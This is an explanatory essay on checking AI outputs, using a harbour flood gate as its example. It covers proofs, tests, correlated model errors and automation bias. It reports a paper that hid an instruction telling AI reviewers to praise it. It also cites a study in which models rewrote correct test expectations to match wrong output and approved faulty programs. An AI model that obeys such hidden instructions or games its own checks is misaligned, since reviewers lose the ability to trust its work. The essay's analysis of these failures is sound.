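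Long-range forecasts also tend to be right or wrong together. If a system forecasts the sea level in 2050 at two hundred harbours and misjudges the melting of Greenland's ice, nearly all of its forecasts will be wrong. Because the forecasts share this source of error, even in 2050 the two hundred results will provide only about as much evidence as a few independent trials.

Another problem is that some forecasts about a policy's effects can never be scored, no matter how long we wait. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that insurers will cut premiums if the authority builds the barrier, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The authority will either build it or not, so only one of these forecasts can be scored, but its decision depends on the difference between them. If it builds the barrier, the system could have an excellent record despite being badly wrong about premiums without one.

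Collecting results from many towns is of limited help in scoring the policy forecast, because towns don't build barriers at random. Towns that build them tend to be richer or to have flooded recently, and insurers would treat those towns differently even without a barrier. A system that had learned only that towns with barriers have lower premiums could forecast premiums well for towns with and without barriers and still be wrong about what building one would do. Scoring the policy forecast would require towns that were alike except for the barrier, for example because a government had allocated barrier funding by lottery.

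Acting on a forecast can also hide whether it was right, just as chemotherapy can hide whether a forecast about a cancer was right. If the authority closes the gate because a system predicts that the water will reach the high street, an evaluator can still check the prediction by measuring the water level on the seaward side. But if the government rescues a bank because a system predicts that it will otherwise collapse, the evaluator usually has no comparable measurement to check.

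## Checking a particular output

Even a system with no usable record can produce an output that is safe to act on, if someone can check that output directly. If a stranger claims that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, anyone can test the claim by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing anything about the stranger. An engineer can check parts of the gate design in the same way. She then has evidence for the claim itself, so she doesn't need to know whether the system is adequate, but she does need to know whether her check is adequate.

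### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions to reach 89, while checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes one multiplication. Design is often similar. Ten possible plate thicknesses, ten beam depths and ten beam spacings give 1,000 possible gates. A designer may have to analyse many of them to find a light one that is strong enough, but checking the finished design takes one analysis.

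The saving is sometimes smaller. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and translating it into a computer-checkable form and checking it took another 17 hours.

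Checking an output can also take far longer than producing it, especially when a claim covers a vast number of cases. An AI system might take a few minutes to write the program that controls the gate, and claim that no combination of its 60 on/off sensor signals will open the gate during a storm. There are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ combinations, so a computer that tried a million a second would need about 36,500 years, and it would still miss faults that depend on the order in which the signals arrive. Testing a random sample isn't enough if failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion as Littlewood and Strigini. A mathematical proof can cover every combination at once, which is one reason to write one despite the effort.

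### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof consists of a statement in a formal language, such as the widely used Lean, and a series of steps leading to it. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the steps. A reader should still check that the author hasn't added an axiom that assumes the result or left a step marked as unproved, both of which Lean can list.

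On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI says that some of the results without one could contain errors.

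Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

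Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is a minimum, since mathematicians had hardly begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about results without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked results first. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a similar release in August, when OpenAI published ten results that all had Lean proofs.

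Without a formal proof, specialists have to check the output, which is slow. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that one attempt OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

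### What a proof about the gate would leave open

Imagine that the gate design comes with a machine-checked proof of the following statement: whenever the water is at most six metres deep on the seaward side and at least two metres deep on the harbour side, the force on each metre of the gate's width is below 170,000 newtons, the most the gate can carry. For still water this is true, since the greatest force is about 161,000 newtons. The gate could still fail in several ways:

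- Someone lowers the water in the harbour to one metre, and the force rises to about 176,000 newtons.
- Waves break against the gate, and the formula for still water no longer applies.
- A river fills the harbour to four metres behind the closed gate while the sea falls back to one. The formula then gives about −75,000 newtons, meaning that the water pushes the gate out to sea. Any negative number is below 170,000, so the statement remains true even if the latches break.
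- The builder uses weaker steel than the drawings require.

The proof is correct in all these cases, but it shows only that the design meets the specification. Someone who knows the harbour still has to judge whether the specification includes the right loads. A useful test is to look for an obviously bad design that meets the specification. A gate with no latches meets this one, so the specification needs another condition.

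A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does prove a solution, so the result probably stands. But anyone who believed the written argument because of the Lean proof was relying on reasoning that no computer had checked.

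The dispute over OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is about which statement was proved. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless further results accompany it. If the objection is right, every line of the code could be correct without proving what the problem requires.

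### Physical tests

A physical test requires the gate or a model of it, a known force and a way to measure how far the steel bends. It shows that a particular piece of steel carried a particular load, so it can expose a bad weld or weak steel, which a proof about the drawings can't. But engineers can apply only a few loads, so a test covers far fewer cases than a proof. Holding 170,000 newtons for an hour on a dry test bed is also little evidence of how the gate will withstand twenty winters of waves and salt.

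Tests on small models can mislead. A steel model a tenth of the gate's size, standing in water a tenth as deep, has the right proportions, but the water pressure and the stresses in the steel are only a tenth as great. The model could pass easily even if the full-size gate would break at half its design load. Engineers who know this can correct for it by applying ten times the pressure.

### Recalculating by a different method

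To check the gate's strength independently, an engineer starts from the drawings and calculates the stresses by a different method. If the AI system used *finite element analysis*, which divides a structure into many small pieces and solves equations for all of them together, she could treat each horizontal beam in the gate as a simple beam and use a textbook formula. If the two answers agree within a few per cent, a slip in either calculation is unlikely, because the methods are prone to different mistakes.

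Comparing two calculations can't reveal an error in anything they share. If both assume a depth of six metres, they won't disagree because that depth is wrong. The engineer should therefore take as little as possible from the system's document. If she copies its list of loads, she is checking only how the system used them.

### Estimates and limiting cases

A hand estimate takes a minute and catches large errors. A cubic metre of seawater weighs roughly 10,000 newtons, so the average pressure on six metres of gate is about 30,000 newtons per square metre, or 180,000 newtons for each metre of width. The two metres of water on the other side push back with about 20,000. The net force is therefore about 160,000 newtons, very close to the exact figure. An output of 16,000 or 1.6 million would clearly be wrong, but the estimate is too rough to rule out 155,000.

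A limiting case is a special case with a known answer. For example, if the water is equally deep on both sides, the net force must be zero. Passing such a test is weak evidence, because wrong formulas can pass too. Say the AI system has used

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho g\,(h_1 - h_2)^2$$

instead of the correct formula, which has $h_1^2 - h_2^2$ in the brackets. The wrong formula gives zero when the depths are equal, and it gives exactly the right force when the harbour is empty. With depths of six and two metres, it gives about 80,000 newtons, half the true load. An engineer who tried only the two special cases would approve it, while the hand estimate would expose it immediately.

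Limiting cases are also among the few immediate checks on the surge forecast. The water level with a 1 in 200 chance each year has to be at least as high as the level with a 1 in 100 chance. If the system's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, but both could still be a metre too low even if they obey it.

### Tracing claims to their sources

The damage analysis depends mainly on facts that other people recorded. A reader can check it by comparing each claim with its source, starting with the figures that contribute most to the total. This catches invented and misread sources, but not mistakes in the sources themselves or sources that the analysis left out, such as the one report that covers the town's worst flood.

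Searching for a cited paper's title takes seconds, but many people skip even this check. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. About one in 277 of the papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Evidently nobody had checked those citations this way before publication.

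### Asking a second AI system

The authority could also ask another AI model to look for errors in the design document. This is usually the cheapest check and the weakest. If the second model reports an error, the engineer can verify it herself, so the report can be very useful even if the model is generally unreliable, but an approval gives her nothing to verify. The document can also influence the model reviewing it. Retraction Watch reports that one published paper contained a hidden instruction telling AI reviewers to give it a good review, written in tiny letters that matched the colour of a graph.

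An approval is worth more if the second model tends to make different mistakes from the first. Software engineers faced this question long before language models. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates *N-version programming* to 1978. In this method, several people separately write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. With three programs, the majority answer is still correct when one fails, as long as neither of the others fails on the same input.

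*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same requirements fail independently. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, 27 programmers each wrote a version, and each version went through a million automated tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

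Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson replied, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent. Their result does not rule out that extra versions help somewhat. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Probably not*, suggests that the benefit may be additive but not multiplicative.

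How often separately written programs fail together depends on how much the inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ², and the average over all inputs is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance adds to that rate unless every input is equally hard. For example, if no program fails on 90% of inputs and each has a 10% chance of failing on the rest, each program fails on 1% of inputs overall. Independent failures would coincide on 0.01% of inputs, but these programs fail together on 0.1%, ten times as many.

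### Different models, same mistakes

Language models may also make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

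Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. An authority that buys its second opinion from another provider therefore gets less independence than it might expect. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, but because the more accurate ones shared more errors, there is little reason to hope that today's stronger models are more independent.

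The chance that a reviewer will approve an error also depends on how often the reviewer is wrong when the first model is, because these percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong. If the reviewer is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and approves any answer that matches its own, it will approve 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If the two models chose their wrong answers at random, it would approve about 17%. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It also underestimated stronger models, because it marked a right answer as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

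Adding reviewers doesn't remove the errors that they all miss. The table covers 1,000 unsound gate designs. Each reviewer catches 90% of the designs whose faults it can detect. In the last column, none of the reviewers can detect the faults in 300 of the designs.

| Number of reviewers | Unsound designs that all approve, no shared blind spot | Unsound designs that all approve, shared blind spot |
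|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 370 |
| 2 | 10 | 307 |
| 3 | 1 | 301 |

If 97% of designs are sound, no number of approvals from the reviewers in the last column can raise the probability that a particular design is sound above about 99.1%. That would meet the authority's own threshold of 98%, but not the 99.8% it needs once it counts the households' losses. The authority would do more good by spending the money for a third model on a different kind of check, such as a load test.

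### Errors in structural and simulation work

Some errors that AI systems make on engineering tasks are easy to find because they stop a program from running. *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025) describes a test in which Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote code to analyse simple frames. Of the errors that made the code invalid, 61.0% were in the definitions of beams and columns, such as element types that don't exist. Another 27.5% concerned the points where members meet, 7.0% the supports and 4.5% the materials.

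Other errors leave a plausible answer. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) ran the same model on beam problems 500 times for each load position. The model was highly reliable when the load was within the span, but it could go wrong when the load was on a support. Checking the limiting case would catch this, because a load on a support passes straight into it without bending the beam. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 failed every frame problem in two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. One faulty frame model had members wrongly joining its supports, which an engineer could see on a plot. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that errors build up as a modelling task takes more steps.

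The latest models do well on harder work. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 finite element programming tasks and compared each program's results with those of a correct one. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a correct program in 87.1% of trials without being able to run any code. Hamdi and colleagues then let six other models run, test and revise their programs, and examined 249 finished programs that were still wrong to see how each model's own checking had failed. They often found more than one fault.

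| Fault in the checking | Share of wrong programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | The model tested only a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general consistency checks | 70.3% | The model took symmetry and similar properties as confirmation that the formulas were right |
| Tests and program shared an error | 28.5% | The model misread a material property in the same way in both |
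| Test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | The model replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after testing | 6.0% | The untested change produced an impossible negative value |
| Tests too lenient | 4.4% | An answer of zero would have passed |

These percentages cover only wrong programs, so they don't show how often models check their work badly. They also rely partly on AI judgment, since three AI judges classified the cases and agreed completely on 104 of them, and a fourth model settled the other 145. The main finding is still believable because the examples are easy to follow and the programs demonstrably gave wrong results.

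Models that wrote programs well didn't always test them well. On average, 49.9% of Fable's tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones, compared with 82.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hamdi and colleagues also paired the two models, with one writing the program and the other testing it without seeing the code. In one trial, Fable's program matched a known solution almost perfectly but was wrong. Astra tested it by moving the whole edge of a simulated object by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved equally, but one didn't. Fable traced this to a mistaken derivative and corrected it.

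The overall results are less impressive than that example. With Fable as tester, 79 of Astra's 85 programs were correct, compared with 70 when Astra worked alone. With the roles reversed, 75 of Fable's 85 programs were correct, compared with 74 when it worked alone. The comparison is rough because the models working alone couldn't run their code, which may explain some of Astra's improvement. In all 170 paired trials, the tester approved the final program after it had passed every test, but 16 of those programs, about 9%, were wrong.

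## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most procedures for using AI outputs end with a human reviewer, who should catch errors that earlier checks missed. At the harbour, the chief engineer would read the gate design and approve or reject it. Her review makes a difference only if she sometimes rejects a design that the system rates as sound, and people often fail to reject such outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

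### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An engineer makes an *error of commission* if she approves an unsound gate because the system rated it sound, and an *error of omission* if she overlooks a cracked weld because the system didn't flag it.

People can also be too suspicious of a system's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a system's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the system is more reliable. Its example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

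A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide both failures. Suppose two reviewers each examine 1,000 gate designs, of which 970 are sound. As before, installing a sound gate saves £2 million, installing an unsound one costs £98 million, and rejecting a design counts as zero.

| | Reviewer who approves everything | Reviewer who looks for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sound designs approved | 970 | 950 |
| Unsound designs rejected | 0 | 20 |
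| Correct decisions | 97% | 97% |
| Average value per design | −£1.00 million | £0.92 million |

The two reviewers are equally accurate, but the first adds nothing. To find out whether a reviewer helps, an experimenter has to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

### How explanations affect the people who read them

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 people who had no medical background. Each person judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole, both with and without help from an AI model that classified ten of them correctly. Some saw only the model's prediction and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

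With these explanations, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Because the AI was usually right, the explanations still improved average accuracy more, by 7.7 points against 4.8, so a company that compared only the averages would choose them even though they made wrong advice more damaging.

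*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI advice changed people's beliefs. In the study, 257 medical students each worked through 15 cases, with five possible drugs and one right answer per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. Its recommendations were right about 73% of the time.

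When the advice was right, students who saw an explanation gave the right drug an average of 93.7%, compared with 87.4% for those who didn't. When the advice was wrong, students who saw an explanation gave the right drug 9.4%, compared with 14.3% for those who didn't. Overall, explanations raised the average by 3.3 points. The harm after wrong advice was greatest for students who had started with the right answer, who gave the right drug only 21.3% if they saw an explanation, compared with 35.7% if they didn't.

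Khanna and colleagues also estimate that explaining every recommendation would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and that explaining them only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. In their model, they assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. The estimates also depend on students at one Chinese medical school being representative of the world's doctors. Multiplying the assumed number of diagnoses by the cost per error and the 3.3-point gain gives about $182 billion, a hundred times the first estimate. Without an explanation for this difference, the dollar figures aren't reliable enough to use.

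### Doctors with AI advice

Xu and colleagues' study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because bad advice could hardly lower the physicians' accuracy. They had to name a disease from a photograph alone, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. With the AI's help they were right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in about 79% of cases, so they must often have declined to put its correct answer first. Expertise probably protected them to some extent, since 320 medical students deferred to the AI more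 on the same task.

| Group | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 623 members of the public | 69.7% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| 153 primary care physicians | 11.5% | about 33% | about 79% |
| 257 medical students | 61.7% | 67.7% to 72.1% | 73.4% |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because the students answered a separate set of questions without AI, and their accuracy with AI is the average probability they gave to the right drug. Still, all three groups did better with AI than without it, and the AI alone would have done even better. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on average across many earlier experiments. Khanna and colleagues cite later evidence that teams of clinicians and AI rarely combine the strengths of both.

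These averages count all errors equally, so they don't show that the authority should do without a reviewer. In the gate example, the reviewer who looked for faults was no more accurate than the system alone, but her review was worth £1.92 million per design.

AI advice can also lead specialists to abandon right answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above 25%, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher.

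### Evidence that people fail to use

Reviewers may also learn little from experience. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

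In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive." The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

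Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) attributes this to "professional laziness", but the design of the task could explain it without any laziness. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she saw very few recoveries without treatment to compare with the rest. The study also doesn't show that AI labels are worse than other labels, because no group saw labels from a human expert. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that didn't attribute the labels to AI.

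The same thing could easily happen at the harbour. If inspectors test only the welds a system flags, they won't find out how many of the others are cracked.

### Do these results apply to engineers and officials?

The people in these experiments were doctors, medical students and members of the public, so the percentages don't apply directly to someone who reviews steel gates. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to expect less automation bias among professionals at work. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, but found much weaker evidence of bias.

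How easily a reviewer can check the output also matters. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people rely less on wrong outputs when checking an output was easier than solving the problem alone. A doctor with one photograph has almost nothing to check an explanation against, but an engineer can recalculate a load. The medical results therefore seem most relevant to hard-to-check outputs like the surge forecast, or to a gate design that the engineer reads without recalculating anything.

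Kahn and colleagues studied a group closer to officials, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy. The cadets identified military targets, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They calibrated their trust in the algorithm better than 702 members of the public of similar age and education did, and were less prone to automation bias. Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets were also responding to a hypothetical scenario in a survey that took about 12 minutes, and no commander was waiting for their answers.

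### When there is twice as much to review

In the experiments, people had only a few cases to judge and little else to do. Software companies show what can happen when AI increases reviewers' workload. A colleague usually reviews a programmer's change before it goes into the company's code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many changes to review.

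Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of changes, down from about 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers with more changes to review probably read each one less carefully, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

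He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, since developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. But that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet, and an authority can't undo a flood barrier the way a developer undoes a program change.

The company was unusually keen on AI, but others report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased. AI-assisted changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the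 changes than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

The arithmetic is similar for gates. Suppose an independent recalculation takes three hours and an engineer has 40 hours a week for reviews. If she receives ten designs a week, she can recalculate them all, but if AI doubles the number to twenty, she can recalculate only thirteen. An authority that uses AI to produce more designs also has to pay for more reviewers or decide openly which designs will go without a full check.

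### Remedies

The most common proposal is for reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduced over-reliance in earlier research. Xu and colleagues compared reviewers who answered first with reviewers who saw the AI's answer first, and found no difference in final accuracy. They still recommend answering first, because fewer people were then "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who saw language-model explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. This measure is weak because each physician saw only two or three wrong recommendations, and one who ignored the AI completely would still have misdiagnosed two such cases about 78% of the time.

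In Khanna and colleagues' study, the students all recorded their own answers first, yet many still abandoned correct answers after receiving wrong advice. A first answer probably needs good evidence behind it to survive a persuasive explanation. For the gate, that answer would come from the £0.1 million independent analysis, which costs far more than a doctor's first impression but is much harder to argue away.

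Xu and colleagues suggest asking for a second human opinion whenever the AI's advice significantly changes someone's first assessment. They didn't test this, but the tumour-cell results show roughly how much extra work it would involve. A second expert would have had to look at 67 of the 560 assessments (12%), including all 38 in which the first expert had abandoned a right answer.

Showing probabilities has had mixed results. Some of the medical students saw a single recommendation, while others saw two drugs with a probability for each. Explanations of wrong advice did more harm in the second format (6.6 points, against 3.1 in the first). But after wrong advice, students who saw both probabilities and explanations gave the right drug 11.6%, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation with an explanation. Although they did somewhat worse when the advice was right, these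 results give little reason to hide the probabilities.

Giving reviewers more time may make their errors smaller but not less frequent. The experts who estimated tumour cells abandoned right answers about equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. The sample was too small for a proper statistical test.

Reviewers may correct more errors if rejecting an AI output takes no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort. If the authority's form asks for one signature to approve a gate but three pages of reasons to reject it, the form encourages approval. The authority could ask for three pages of reasons for either decision.

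A manager can also plant known errors among the real designs and remove them before construction. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Planting errors would give reviewers more faults to find and let the manager measure how many they catch. By the formula for trials without a failure, a reviewer would have to catch all of 29 planted faults to show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of such faults. At £0.1 million per review, the 29 reviews would cost £2.9 million, which makes sense only for a firm that reviews many gates. The planted faults also have to resemble the ones that the system really makes.

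Prompting reviewers to look for contrary evidence takes much less effort. The physicians who misjudged the useless drug might have done better if someone had asked them how many *untreated* patients recovered, although the experiment didn't test this. Before approving the gate, an engineer could be required to write down what would make it fail. According to Digital Health Insights, Vinas also recommends training in critical thinking, which has reduced mistaken beliefs about cause and effect.

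Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save human reviewers any work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. After the projects adopted it, the people responsible for the code had about 10% more changes to review and about 14% more comments on each.

### What a reviewer's signature is evidence of

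A signature shows that a named person had the chance to reject the design and didn't. It may also make her legally answerable, but its value as evidence about the gate depends on how she reviews, which can't be seen from the signature. If 97% of designs are sound, approval from the reviewer who approves everything leaves the probability that this design is sound at 97%. Approval from the reviewer who looks for faults raises it to 950/960, or about 99%. That meets the authority's own threshold, but not the higher threshold that includes the households' losses.

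The authority can often tell them apart by asking how many designs each reviewer has rejected. If 3% of designs are unsound, a run of 200 has about a 0.2% chance of containing no unsound design, so a reviewer who has approved 200 in a row has almost certainly approved an unsound one. The authority should also ask to see a reviewer's calculations. If she took the depths from the harbour survey and calculated a load of 161,000 newtons per metre herself, another engineer can check that figure. The authority then has evidence about the gate that came from neither the AI system nor her opinion of it.

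## Engineering practice: credibility assessment and responsible charge

Engineers had to decide how much evidence to demand, and from whom, long before they used AI systems. They have two main approaches. The first requires a model's users to provide more evidence the more a decision depends on the model and the worse a mistake would be. The second puts a licensed engineer in *responsible charge*, meaning that the engineer directly controls the work and is personally accountable for it.

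### From the space shuttle to medical devices

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. While the crew were in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model tested only on far smaller pieces of foam. NASA later wrote a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. Under the first version, from 2008, the people presenting a model's results scored the evidence for them from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including how well the model had matched real measurements and how qualified its users were. A decision-maker could then see, for example, that a model had sound mathematics but poor input data, which an overall verdict would hide.

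The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) later wrote V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers using it first define their question and the model's context of use, then assess the risk of relying on the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drew on V&V 40 for only the first three of the seven steps in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). That makes sense because later steps deal with the evidence itself, and a model that has learned from data needs different evidence from one that solves known equations.

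### The FDA's seven steps

The draft covers AI models that produce information about whether a drug is safe, effective or well made. A company has to establish a model's *credibility*, which the FDA defines as trust in its performance in a particular context of use, based on evidence. The steps are:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence on the question.
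3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

In the third step, companies assess *model risk*, the possibility that the model's output will lead to a wrong decision that does harm. The result determines how demanding the later steps are. Model risk combines two ratings. *Model influence* is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence on the question. *Decision consequence* is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be, given its severity and probability. Companies rate the consequence without regard to how they use the model, so adding other evidence lowers the influence but not the consequence.

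The FDA gives two invented examples:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| What the AI model does | Predicts each person's risk of a life-threatening reaction | Examines images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
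| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The rating for Drug B depends on which faults the sample can reveal. If a machine underfills every vial, staff will find the fault by measuring a few. But if 1% of vials are underfilled at random and staff measure 50, they have a 60% chance of finding no underfilled vials, so the company still depends mostly on the AI model to catch scattered faults. Other evidence reduces a model's influence only over the errors that the evidence could reveal.

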